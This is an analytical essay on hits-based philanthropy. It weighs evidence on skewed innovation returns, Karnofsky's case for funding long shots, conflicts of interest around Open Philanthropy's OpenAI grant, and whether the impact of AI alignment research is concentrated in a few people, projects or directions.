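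Incremental work should bring each company a gain roughly proportional to its existing business. Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025), a column by one of the researchers, describes a test of this with more than 2,000 radio stations. As predicted, stations with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013, and no station seemed to have pulled far ahead of the rest by doing something new. Among about 100 newspapers, the larger ones did somewhat better than proportional growth would predict.

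The researchers then classified 2,400 leading websites and apps from 2013. Incremental work produced about 6% of the value they could observe. That share would still be below 18% even if all the value from smaller firms outside the sample were incremental. Five industries, four in media and entertainment and one in retail, accounted for 97% of the value from novel work.

The contrast in tails is convincing, but it doesn't show that novel projects are better bets. A list of leading products leaves out nearly all the novel attempts that failed, so it can't show the average return on trying. The definition of novel work also seems to include success, because the column describes successful novel work as the kind that creates a new category or changes who leads a market. Finally, these were commercial products, and many grew because their users attracted more users. Laboratory results may not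 spread this way.

Drug research, which is closer to science, gives some support for the same pattern. Grabowski and Vernon note that the best-selling drugs were usually the first or second of a new chemical class, and that the most novel compounds also faced the greatest scientific, regulatory and commercial risks. Even within one field, a funder who backs new approaches should probably expect a much more extreme spread of results than one who backs careful extensions of existing work.

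### Profit, public value and irreplaceability

Nearly all the monetary estimates in these studies are of private value, meaning what the owner of an invention gains. Pakes estimated only the gain from holding a patent, which he thought might be a small fraction of what the idea itself earned. A cheap vaccine can save many lives and bring its inventor little, and a theorem earns no royalties. There is no good reason to expect owners to capture the same share of the benefit from every invention, so social value may be more or less skewed than private value.

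Competition can also make private rewards more unequal than the contributions behind them. Grabowski and Vernon point out that companies that enter a drug market late tend to get a much smaller share. If two companies develop similar drugs a few months apart, the first drug may earn several times as much as the second, although patients would have lost little without the first.

For a philanthropic funder, the value of a discovery depends on how much sooner it arrives because of the funded project. If a result is worth b per year and would have arrived t years later without the project, the project's counterfactual impact is roughly b × t. A result worth $100 million a year that a rival would have found one month later adds about $8 million. A result worth $5 million a year that nobody else would have found for ten years adds $50 million, though it may be far less famous.

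Counterfactual impact is therefore less skewed than fame if the biggest prizes attract the most competitors. In the race model of Scherer and colleagues, the top tenth of first entrants earned between 45% and 55% of profits in three runs where prizes were unequal and the number of rivals did not depend on the prize. When larger prizes drew more rivals, the share fell to between 29% and 40%. The real profit data looked more like the first case, which suggests that competition does not fully erode the largest prizes in commercial invention. Neither citations nor royalties can show whether scientists crowd into the most valuable problems more than companies do.

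Licence income, drug profits, owners' valuations and patent renewal decisions all show that the private value of inventions is strongly skewed, so this finding is well established even without evidence from venture capital. For research whose results nobody sells, the evidence is mainly counts of papers and citations, which have thinner tails and an unknown link to counterfactual impact.

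## The argument for hits-based giving, premise by premise

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, set out the case for hits-based giving in a 2016 essay on its website. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out malaria nets. He wrote the essay partly to explain to GiveWell's followers why his new organisation would often fund projects backed by very little evidence.

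He argues, roughly, that a funder should choose grants by expected value, and that the best grants by that standard are often likely to fail, because a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does. He also claims that a funder who works hard at it can tell promising long shots from bad ones. If these premises hold, the funder should accept a high failure rate and drop any rule that would have blocked the biggest successes.

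The argument fails unless funders can tell good long shots from bad ones. The average long shot may well be worthless, so a funder who can't choose among them might do more good by buying malaria nets.

### Maximising expected value

Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he considers them equally good. Most funders he had met strongly preferred either big risks or proven programmes, but he saw no reason to prefer one over the other.

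Calling the grants equal means treating 5,000 deaths prevented as exactly ten times as good as 500. This is easier to accept for lives than for private wealth, since a second fortune usually adds less to an investor's life than the first. The funder also has to accept that every grant may fail. Ten grants that each have a 10% chance of success have a 35% chance of producing no hit at all, although Karnofsky later described a typical set of ten such grants as nine failures and one huge hit.

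A bigger problem is that the 10% is hard to estimate. If the real chance is 2%, the risky grant prevents 100 deaths in expectation and the safe one prevents five times as many. Karnofsky admits that precise estimates are often impossible, so he suggests an approximation: asking how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. He also considers whether a cause is tractable, meaning that more work on it could realistically make progress. Even so, this method probably favours grand projects, because people can easily imagine a payoff a thousand times larger but rarely lower their estimate of the odds a thousandfold to match.

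Open Philanthropy at first hoped to compare all its grants by a single estimate of good done per dollar. For a long time its benchmark was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. By 2018 it had stopped using one scale for the whole budget. Karnofsky explained why in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, a public conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill. If you value a chicken's experience at 1% of a human's, you should spend everything on farm animals and nothing on global health, but if you value it at 0.001%, you should do the reverse. He didn't trust himself to pick the right number, so he preferred to split the money into several pots with different assumptions and do the most good possible within each.

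Future generations cause the same difficulty, because a project's estimated value depends far more on whether you count them than on its chance of success. Karnofsky gave a very rough estimate that spending on faster vaccine development would cost $245 trillion for each human extinction it prevented. That is about $35,000 per death prevented if you count only the seven billion or so people then alive, and almost nothing if you count everyone who might ever live.

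Alexander Berger, who now runs the organisation under its new name, Coefficient Giving, defended the same compromise in a 2025 essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review. He quoted a co-founder's warning that maximising any single thing is dangerous unless you are very sure it is the right thing. Expected value can therefore help a funder choose between two AI safety grants, but it doesn't settle how much money AI safety should get.

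### Three historical hits

Karnofsky's main evidence that long shots can be the best grants is historical. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying agricultural scientists to breed more productive crops for poor countries. One of them, Norman Borlaug, later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Karnofsky told the story in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode from a careers charity that Open Philanthropy's main donors fund. He said the work started in Mexico and spread as scientists adapted the crops to other climates, and that India went from importing wheat to exporting it. His essay quotes Wikipedia's statement that people credit this "Green Revolution" with saving over a billion people from starvation.

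The foundation can't take credit for saving all of those lives. Governments and farmers had to adopt the new crops, and someone else might have bred similar ones later. But the argument holds even if the foundation deserves credit for only one life in every thousand, which is a million lives. Berger puts the cost of saving a life through well-studied health programmes at around $5,000, so saving a million lives that way would cost around $5 billion. The foundation could have wasted billions in today's money on other projects and still have done well.

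Whether the project was a long shot is less clear. According to Karnofsky, scientists in rich countries were already good at breeding crops for their own climates, and the foundation paid for similar work elsewhere. If that work had a 50% chance of producing better wheat, it is a good example of neglected research with an enormous payoff but not of a grant that would probably fail.

The contraceptive pill is a better example of a donor funding work that others wouldn't. In the 1950s the activist Margaret Sanger knew of a scientist, Gregory Pincus, who had studied fertility in rabbits and might be able to develop a pill. Katharine McCormick, a biologist and women's rights activist, gave $40,000 for the research. Karnofsky cites Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*, which credits McCormick as the only funder of crucial early work. Governments had little interest in such a controversial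 subject. As Karnofsky remembers the story, the makers at first had to sell the pill for another purpose, and a label warning that it might prevent pregnancy served to advertise it as a contraceptive.

Other funders stayed away because of the controversy, so their absence is weak evidence about whether the science was promising. This makes it more plausible that McCormick's money made a difference. We still don't know how long the pill would have taken without her. If another donor would have turned up five years later, her money made the pill available five years sooner, which is still an astonishing result for $40,000.

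Karnofsky's remaining case is the American conservative legal movement. His source is Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, which describes donors who spent heavily on long-term goals with no way of predicting success. Teles argues that they profoundly changed how the legal profession works and raised the intellectual standing of political conservatism. Karnofsky chose his cases for the size of their effects, whether good or bad, and said in the podcast that people disagree about this one. The case shows that long-term spending on ideas can change a country, but anyone who thinks the change was for the worse should count it as a very large loss.

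Karnofsky chose all three cases because they had succeeded, and in 2018 he himself called such case studies "cherry-picked". He had started from a casebook of a hundred philanthropic successes, looked for patterns, and then paid historians to check some of the more interesting stories. He gave less attention to failures because, he argued, there are many more ways to fail than to succeed. He did mention a colleague's finding that early hype may have held back nanotechnology and cryonics as academic fields.

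In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky acknowledges possible survivorship bias, the error of studying only the winners. He replies that he wasn't choosing from a huge number of candidates, because each of these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That helps a little, but we need a list of grants. A large foundation makes a great many, and we can't learn much about the rest from the one that people remember decades later. A fair test would choose a set of foundations and a period without regard to results, then count the hits and failures among all the grants those foundations made. Karnofsky offers no such count. His cases show that one hit can be large enough to make up for a great many failures, but they don't show how often a funder should expect a hit.

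### Where philanthropists have an advantage

Karnofsky also argues that long shots suit philanthropists better than they suit other institutions. Governments and investors have more money, but governments have to justify their spending to a wide public and investors have to make a profit. A philanthropist can support an unproven idea for decades without doing either.

A funder who answers to nobody can support a bad idea for decades. But this freedom also makes neglected work easier to find, and grants to neglected work have more counterfactual impact. Karnofsky hesitates to fund anything that looks like a good fit for another funder, because that funder either would have funded it soon anyway or had a good reason to say no.

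Neglected work doesn't have to be risky, however. When Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell, Berger expected the best opportunities to be either well-studied programmes with quick feedback or long shots with enormous payoffs, because he thought grants in between would combine some of the risk with none of the upside. Experience has made him less sure, and by 2025 he believed that excellent grants could have any level of risk. His examples from the middle were policy advocacy and scientific research.

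Those are the same kinds of work as Karnofsky's historical hits. Berger gives no figures, so this is only an experienced grantmaker's impression. But it fits the indifference to risk in Karnofsky's own example better than the suggestion that the best philanthropy is likely to fail. A funder who compares expected values should end up funding some long shots, but has no reason to favour a project because its odds are low.

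### Does the investing analogy hold?

Karnofsky compares philanthropy with venture capital and refers readers to *Black Swan Farming*, an essay by Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator. Graham (2012) estimated that the companies Y Combinator had funded were worth about $10 billion altogether. Two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three-quarters of that.

Graham thinks the best startup ideas tend to look bad at first, because someone else would already have taken any obviously good one. Facebook, for example, sounded to him like a way for students to waste time. In his view, a startup's chance of becoming enormous is therefore not a fixed fraction of its chance of doing reasonably well, so an investor can't just back the startups that seem likely to do well. Karnofsky's ideal grant similarly supports an extremely important idea whose potential the funder sees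 and most of the world doesn't.

Graham also warns that the vast majority of ideas that look bad really are bad. If most people think a proposal is foolish, that is a reason to expect less of it, and the funder needs other information to outweigh that reason.

Early signs of success can also mislead an investor. In one Y Combinator batch, 33 of the 35 startups that tried to raise more money succeeded. Graham saw such high rates as evidence of excessive caution. Y Combinator could take about ten times as much risk as the next investors, and he calculated that only about 30% of its startups should be able to raise significant funding. He admitted that he could never accept such a low figure. A grantmaker who judges early grants by their follow-on funding may likewise mistake excessive caution for success.

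But Y Combinator does eventually find out which companies have won, which Graham says takes about two years. In the podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said that philanthropy needs between five and twenty years to show its impact, and even then no sale or stock market listing puts a price on it.

Losses also tend to push bad investors out of the market. A venture capitalist who keeps losing clients' money will eventually struggle to raise another fund, though this can take a long time. Most of the investors Jackson and Strebulaev studied had made no cumulative profit. A foundation with a single rich donor can continue as long as that donor is satisfied. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman quotes a similar point MacAskill made about GiveWell in 2012, that businesses have profit or loss as a natural check on their work, while research often has no such check.

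Karnofsky thinks many of the differences between philanthropy and investing make a hits-based approach even more suitable for philanthropists, because they don't need a profit. This explains why they can back long shots, but gives no reason to think they would choose good ones. Venture capitalists get much clearer feedback, yet the partners whom Kerr and colleagues studied could barely predict which of the startups they funded would do best. Venture firms compensate by funding startups in stages. Philanthropists can do the same, but only where early results help predict later ones.

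### Choosing long shots without the usual rules

Karnofsky admits that hits are rare and probably hard to predict. He still rejects several ordinary rules for choosing grants, because he thinks a good rule shouldn't systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable.

One such rule is to require strong evidence. Good evidence takes sustained, well-funded work to collect, so if a subject already has plenty of it, other funders have probably already supported it. Another rule is to defer to experts, even though changing their minds could itself be a hit. Karnofsky would be worried if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with him, but where experts disagree he is willing to side with some of them.

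Karnofsky also doesn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Staff who are thinking about the public explanation may avoid a grant whose case is complicated. His example is macroeconomic policy, on which Open Philanthropy had formed its views over years of conversations and reading. To prevent this, its staff wrote first for internal decision-makers, and once they had approved the basic idea, other staff wrote a public version. He still wanted the public version to give the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process behind the decision.

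His principle for rejecting rules is based only on the hits that a rule would block. Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, ten of which would be hits, and enough money for 100. Choosing at random would produce one hit on average. Suppose that a demand for evidence removes half of the hits and 90% of everything else. That leaves five hits among 104 proposals. Funding 100 of those at random would produce nearly five hits on average, almost five times as many as without the rule, even though the rule removed half of the hits.

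Requiring strong evidence does harm only if it excludes a larger share of the hits than of the failures. It could do so if the best ideas usually look bad. Neither Karnofsky nor Graham gives figures that would settle this, because getting them would require following up rejected proposals.

Karnofsky replaces these rules with the judgement of a few well-informed people. He wants each field to have a specialist who knows its research, organisations and people, and very few others to have a veto. He thinks large committees tend to agree on something defensible and seldom on something extraordinary. He prefers to support strong leaders and attach few conditions to the money. His ideal proposal sounds strange at first, but the specialist turns out to have thought carefully about every objection.

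A clever enthusiast can pass that last test, with a thoughtful answer to every objection, and still be wrong. The specialist's sources also have reasons to be polite. Karnofsky said in the 2018 podcast that practically everyone who advises a funder hopes for money now or later, and he repeated a joke that people who become philanthropists never again tell a bad joke, because everybody laughs. He thought one of the worst qualities a grantmaker could have was being someone people won't tell the truth to.

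By 2018 Open Philanthropy gave its specialists more freedom on some grants than on others. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, its president and one of its main donors, had to be convinced of the case for half of each specialist's grants, measured in dollars. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might be convinced if they knew more. The last 10% needed only a short email and went ahead after 24 hours unless someone saw a serious problem. This could help test Karnofsky's claim about judgement. If the 10% turned out about as well as the half they had examined closely, the close examination probably added little.

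### Friends and conflicts of interest

Specialists tend to be friends with other specialists, so relying on their judgement creates conflicts of interest. Karnofsky wrote that he lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that he valued their opinions more than most people's. If he barred friends from advising him or seeking grants, he might miss one of the few projects that would account for most of Open Philanthropy's impact.

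As safeguards, he proposed that staff tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and ask how their friendships might be affecting them. They would also learn the important issues themselves where practical, and consult colleagues without such ties.

A large grant soon raised these issues. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and its influence on safety, and relatively little from the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the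 same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy justified its grant to OpenAI partly by its willingness to spend a lot on a small chance of very large impact, and said that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". It also predicted that if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important. OpenAI did become so, which counts in favour of the judgement behind the grant. But OpenAI's importance doesn't show whether the board seat made it safer, which was the grant's purpose.

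Hoffman, writing soon afterwards, found the personal ties worrying because Open Philanthropy had not made a clear and compelling case for this particular grant. Nepotism was not Hoffman's central objection, though, and Hoffman largely agreed with Open Philanthropy's view of the risks from AI. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company whose president is Daniela Amodei, by then his wife. This shows how hard it can be to keep work and personal relationships apart in such a small field, though it isn't evidence of his motives in 2017.

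Since August 2017, outsiders have had less information about relationships relevant to Open Philanthropy's grants. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, staff had to report these relationships internally, but public explanations of grants generally stopped mentioning them. Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, citing the privacy of its staff and grantees.

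The heavy tail gives a funder a good reason to listen to an applicant's friends, but a much weaker reason to let someone with a conflict of interest take part in the decision. A friend can explain why a strange project is promising, and someone without a personal stake can then approve or reject it, with very little information lost. Karnofsky's safeguards require conflicted staff to consult uninvolved colleagues, but not to hand over the decision. In a tiny organisation there may be nobody else who understands the project, but this excuse becomes weaker as the organisation grows.

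Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that close ties provide useful context but also create conflicts. Donors can now have conflicts too. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and is likely to be one of two main channels for new giving from the AI boom. TNW argued in 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Reporting a relationship to a colleague won't help with this dependence, because the whole organisation has the same donors.

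### What would count against the funder?

If a funder expects most grants to fail, it can explain away almost any failure. Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy had come to treat other people's trust as evidence of its own success. GiveWell tracked its impact by website visits and the money people gave on its advice. Its staff then moved into more speculative grants, and the main donor's continued confidence seemed to confirm that the grants were good. Hoffman wrote that no one had built up an objective record of benefits at any stage.

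Hoffman's main example was VillageReach, a charity that worked on immunisation logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell estimated that the charity could save a life for $1,000, which led donors to give it more than $2 million. GiveWell later told Hoffman that it had found reasons to doubt its original conclusion, but it kept including those donations in its published total. Hoffman wanted funders to check actual results before taking on more money and responsibility, even if this delayed some good programmes.

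The delay could be long, since Karnofsky expected hits to take five to twenty years. But a funder that states its odds doesn't have to wait for certainty. If it says each grant has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of making 50 independent grants without one is only 0.5%, so such a record would be strong evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. If it had claimed a 1% chance, the same record would be unsurprising. The objection that nothing could prove the funder wrong therefore applies mainly to funders that never state their odds or never say beforehand what would count as a hit.

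By 2018 Open Philanthropy was asking its staff to attach numerical predictions to grants. Such predictions can count against a funder if someone checks them and the results affect later decisions. Open Philanthropy announced a vaguer test for its OpenAI grant. It planned informal annual reviews and a deeper one after three years to assess whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. Reasonable people could disagree about that given the same facts, and the reviewers would be judging their own executive director's influence.

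Karnofsky's essay also offers ways to judge a funder's behaviour before any results are in. He distinguishes hits-based giving from arrogance, which he associates with claiming certainty and jumping to conclusions. A good hits-based funder admits doubt, studies the case against its ideas, and doesn't lie to people or coerce them for the sake of the mission. Outsiders can check some of this. A funder that meets these standards may still pick bad projects, but the low odds of success don't excuse failing to meet them.

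Some of Open Philanthropy's early grants are now old enough for a provisional judgment. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that they were showing "material signs" of impact. In his essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review, he cites a grant that let a part-time housing campaigner, Brian Hanlon, work full-time. Hanlon went on to found a group that helped win a 2025 California law allowing more apartments near public transport. The law could lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes. Berger also cites early support for MATS, a research fellowship that has trained hundreds of people, more than 80% of whom have gone on to work in AI safety and security.

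These are real successes, but they don't show what would have happened without the money. Some of the fellows would have gone into AI safety anyway, and many other people worked for the housing law. Berger also chose the examples himself, as Karnofsky had chosen the historical ones. Berger does mention disappointments. He regrets not funding work on lead poisoning sooner, and says the world's response to COVID-19 was deeply inadequate despite Open Philanthropy's earlier spending on pandemic preparedness. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, he notes that Katharine Collins, who now works for the organisation, co-invented a malaria vaccine as a graduate student and deserves much more of the credit than the organisation's later funding.

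## Is the impact of alignment research heavy-tailed?

The claim that alignment research is heavy-tailed may mean that most of the important work comes from a few people, a few projects, or a few research directions (approaches that many projects share, such as studying the internal workings of AI models). If a few people matter most, a funder should find them and support whatever they choose to work on. If a few projects matter most but nobody can repeat a success, past success is a poor reason to fund someone. If a few directions matter most, a competent researcher working on one of them will achieve more than a brilliant researcher working on something else.

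Evidence for one of these claims can easily look like evidence for another. If a hundred equally able researchers are split evenly across ten directions, and only one direction turns out to matter for the AI systems that companies eventually build, then ten people will have done all the useful work. A ranking of individuals by impact would look extremely unequal even though all of them were equally talented.

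Leo Gao, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls research impact "super super long tailed" in *leogao's Shortform*, a series of short online posts. He writes that most well-executed research is still useless because it went in the wrong direction. This is his impression, and he gives no data for it.

### Multiplying a researcher's strengths

The usual argument for a heavy tail among people starts from what a researcher needs: time, ability, good collaborators, computing power, and taste, which is a sense of which problems are worth working on. Someone with wonderful taste and no free time produces nothing. Output therefore behaves more like a product than a sum:

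Y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ · x₄ · x₅

Each x is a researcher's strength on one factor, and a typical researcher scores 1 on all five. A researcher who is twice as good on every factor produces 2⁵, or 32, times as much. If the strengths were added instead of multiplied, the same researcher would produce only twice as much.

The figure of 32 assumes that doubling any one factor doubles output, which is generous, since doubling computing power rarely doubles results. If doubling a factor raises output by only 41% (an exponent of one half), doubling all five multiplies output by 5.7.

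How much such people matter also depends on how many there are. Suppose that on each of the five factors, one researcher in ten is twice as good as typical and everyone else is typical. If the five advantages are independent, only one person in 100,000 has them all, and the top tenth of researchers produce about 25% of the total. If the same people always have all five, each of them produces 32 times the typical amount, and together they produce 78% of the total.

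Real strengths vary more smoothly. Suppose each is lognormal, and someone one standard deviation above the middle is 1.5 times as good as the median researcher. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two strengths, the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of

σ = ln(1.5) · √(5 · (1 + 4ρ))

and the top 1% of researchers produce a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve.

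| Correlation between strengths | σ | Share of output from top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.41 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 0.91 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.03 | 38% |

The correlation between the factors therefore matters about as much as the fact that they multiply. It is probably positive across everyone who might do research, because talented people attract good collaborators and employers give them more computing power. It may be much lower among people who already have jobs or grants. An employer who hires anyone strong enough overall will take some people with great research taste who program badly and some excellent programmers with no research taste, but nobody who is weak at both. This selection weakens the correlation among the people hired.

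Some strengths can also substitute for others or come from outside. A grant can buy time and computing power, and a good organisation can supply collaborators. If every researcher had equal amounts of those three, someone twice as good as a typical colleague in both taste and ability would produce four times as much. In practice, funders and employers often give stronger researchers more. If output is the product of these five factors, extra computing power adds the most when it goes to the strongest researcher, so a sensible funder will increase the inequality. Some of the observed tail would then come from how funders and employers distributed resources.

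Multiplying factors also produces little inequality if people differ only modestly on each one. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, multiplied two factors that vary about as much as IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1% accounted for 1.6% of the total. Five such factors would raise that share to only about 2%. IQ points don't measure research output, and a person who scores 130 may be far more than 1.3 times as productive as one who scores 100. But to tell whether multiplication produces a heavy tail, you also have to know how much researchers differ on each factor, and nobody has measured taste.

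### What citations and events show

Much alignment research now takes place within machine learning, where citations are extremely concentrated. Among 5,155 papers from 2016 at twelve leading conferences, the top 1% had received 52.7% of citations by the early 2020s, and a single paper had received 11.6%. The bottom half shared 2.8%. Citations are much less concentrated in the general scientific literature, where the top 1% or so of the 1981 papers discussed earlier received about 15%.

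Citations appear to be less concentrated among researchers than among papers. About 26,000 researchers led at least one paper at the same conferences between 2016 and 2020, and the top 1% of them received 35.5% of the citations to papers the group had led. The figures for researchers and papers cover different periods, so this isn't a clean comparison. But you would expect a gap if even very good researchers write many papers that few people cite.

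Researchers who are well cited in one period also tend to be well cited in the next. Among those who first led a paper at these conferences in 2015, the logarithms of their citations for 2016–17 and for 2018–20 had a correlation of 0.55, so the earlier citations account for about 30% of the variation in the later ones. Luck alone could not produce this correlation. Skill could explain it, and so could the rewards of early success, since a well-cited student gets a better job, stronger collaborators, more computing power and more readers for the next paper.

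*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all research on generative AI, the companies produced 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations, with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper and the universities averaged 22. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the most-cited 1%.

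Such totals can depend heavily on a single paper. The data seem to leave out OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's other generative AI research in the data has 17,709 citations in total. If the missing paper were added, it would account for 42% of the company's citations in the data.

This is good evidence that attention is concentrated in a few companies, but weak evidence on whether a few people or projects do most of the important work. The companies may get more citations because they have the largest models and the most computing power, or because they hire the best researchers and choose the most fruitful topics, and citation counts can't separate these explanations. Strauss and colleagues also point out that the counts don't measure originality, since universities often develop the basic concepts that companies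 then refine.

Research directions are even harder to compare. A 2026 dataset sorts 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as new organisations, papers and grants, into 18 directions. Philosophy and strategy made up 67% of the nine events up to 2013 but only 6% of the events since 2024, while technical work rose to about 60%. Anthropic appears the most often of any organisation in the recent period, but in only 9 of the 82 events that were not about money.

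Counting events can't show whether impact is heavy-tailed, because founding an influential institute and founding a forgotten one each count as one event. The compiler also warns that the number of events reflects how much was recorded, and recent years got far more attention.

The same project's counts of papers in each direction are very uneven. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains models to give answers people prefer, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, rose from 69 to 657. These counts are only rough, because the search terms were broad and some papers fall under several headings. RLHF also grew because companies use it to build commercial products, so a direction can become very large for reasons that have little to do with reducing risk.

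Experts can't easily fill this gap, because the value of a research direction depends on what future AI systems look like. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research, and evaluations that test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. A method that depends on the details of one kind of system may be worthless for another. Nearly all the language-processing techniques developed before 2018 became irrelevant within a few years, and alignment methods could too. This is a plausible reason to expect a heavy tail across directions, but also to doubt that anyone can pick the right one early.

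### Pace and Ngo on replacement

Citations measure success, but a funder wants counterfactual impact. This distinction was central to a public debate in Berkeley in 2018, when Ben Pace, of the online forum LessWrong, and Richard Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued about whether people worried about AI should go into policy. Ngo wrote up both sides in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (Ngo, 2018), and Pace agreed that its account of their main disagreements was broadly accurate.

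Pace believed that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so people who want to do good should work hard to learn to use high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally achieve something enormous. He thought policy was a bad place to find such wins or learn to think that way.

Ngo agreed that success had become far more skewed, but did not agree that impact had. He argued that if Facebook hadn't become the leading social network, MySpace would have. Similarly, Yahoo would have taken Google's place, and Leibniz discovered calculus independently of Newton. The replacements might have been somewhat worse, but probably not by much. In a global market, a slightly better product can earn vastly more than its nearest rival, so anyone who judges the winner's impact by its size will greatly overestimate it.

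This argument needs one more assumption than it seems to. As before, impact is a result's yearly value, S, times the number of years by which the project brings it forward, t. If both are lognormal, with standard deviations σ_S and σ_t for their logarithms and a correlation of ρ between those logarithms, the logarithm of impact has a standard deviation of

√(σ_S² + σ_t² + 2ρ · σ_S · σ_t)

Impact is less skewed than success only if ρ is below −σ_t/(2σ_S). For example, if σ_S = 1.5 and σ_t = 1, the top 1% of results by success hold about 20% of all success. With the same values, the top 1% by impact hold about 30% of all impact if delay is unrelated to success, but only about 10% if ρ is −0.7.

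Replacement thus thins the tail only when the biggest successes are the ones others were about to achieve. That is plausible for social networks and search engines, where many companies chase the same prize. It is less clear for alignment research, especially in 2018, when few people did it and nobody got rich from it. The earlier drug data also suggested that competition doesn't fully erode the largest payoffs, even in a commercial field.

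One commenter on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* raised a different problem with the MySpace example. A replacement may arrive just as fast but lead to a different outcome. An early design choice can attract a certain audience, and once the company depends on that audience, it is hard for the company to change course or for a rival with a better design to catch up. Which company wins might therefore make a large difference to a billion users. The commenter could think of only minor examples, with Twitter perhaps the best, and was not fully convinced. The idea may matter more for alignment, because the first workable training method could become the standard even if a safer one was a year away.

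Ngo could think of few technologies that would not have appeared without one small group. Another commenter replied that some inventions come long after people could have built them, often because nobody cared about the problem until a disaster. A funder who wants counterfactual impact should therefore probably look for problems that nobody yet has a reason to solve.

Ngo also thought that Pace was conflating ambitious goals with risky methods. A startup with a crazy idea, he argued, may do best to join Y Combinator and follow the standard advice. Similarly, he thought ordinary methods such as policy work might serve the unusual goal of reducing the risk from AI. He admitted that a small group did seem to be having a large influence on how people thought about existential risk, which fitted Pace's view better than his own. His tentative explanation was that a group can find one excellent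 idea and exploit it for years without being exceptional at anything else, as some famous investors have.

Whether to seek variance may depend on how well things are going. Suppose the world needs 100 points of safety to avoid disaster and is heading for 90. A project that reliably adds 5 points still leaves it short, while a gamble with equal odds of adding or removing 15 points gives it a 50% chance of safety. If the world is heading for 110, the same gamble creates a 50% chance of disaster. A commenter suggested that this might explain the whole disagreement, if Pace thought we were below the threshold and Ngo thought we were above it. As another commenter objected, real risk has no such sharp threshold, and lowering it is worthwhile from any starting point. Still, people who agree on how heavy-tailed impact is can disagree about whether to take such gambles.

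### Ngo's change of mind

Around the end of 2025, Ngo wrote that he used to not really believe in heavy-tailed impact but now did. Someone had asked why he no longer thought much of public outreach. He had once assumed that people who worried about AI early were just lucky to be more right than academics about its progress, and that entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel had kept getting lucky too. He now believed that people can be good and not just lucky, so he wanted to reach the very best people and had lost interest in recruiting large numbers and hoping that something good came of it.

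His reasons were mostly personal. He said that psychological blocks had kept him from accepting that some people were skilled enough to keep succeeding. He had also met many exceptional people and had watched the 2023 OpenAI board crisis up close. Such experience can be informative, but it is hard for others to check.

He changed his mind about whether a few people are much better than the rest, but that doesn't answer his 2018 argument that success differs from impact because someone else would have done the work. Evidence that Musk is skilled rather than lucky doesn't answer it either, since a highly skilled person can still be replaceable if someone almost as skilled would have done the same work. To conclude that the impact of the best people is heavy-tailed, he also needs a reason to think that nobody else would have done what they did.

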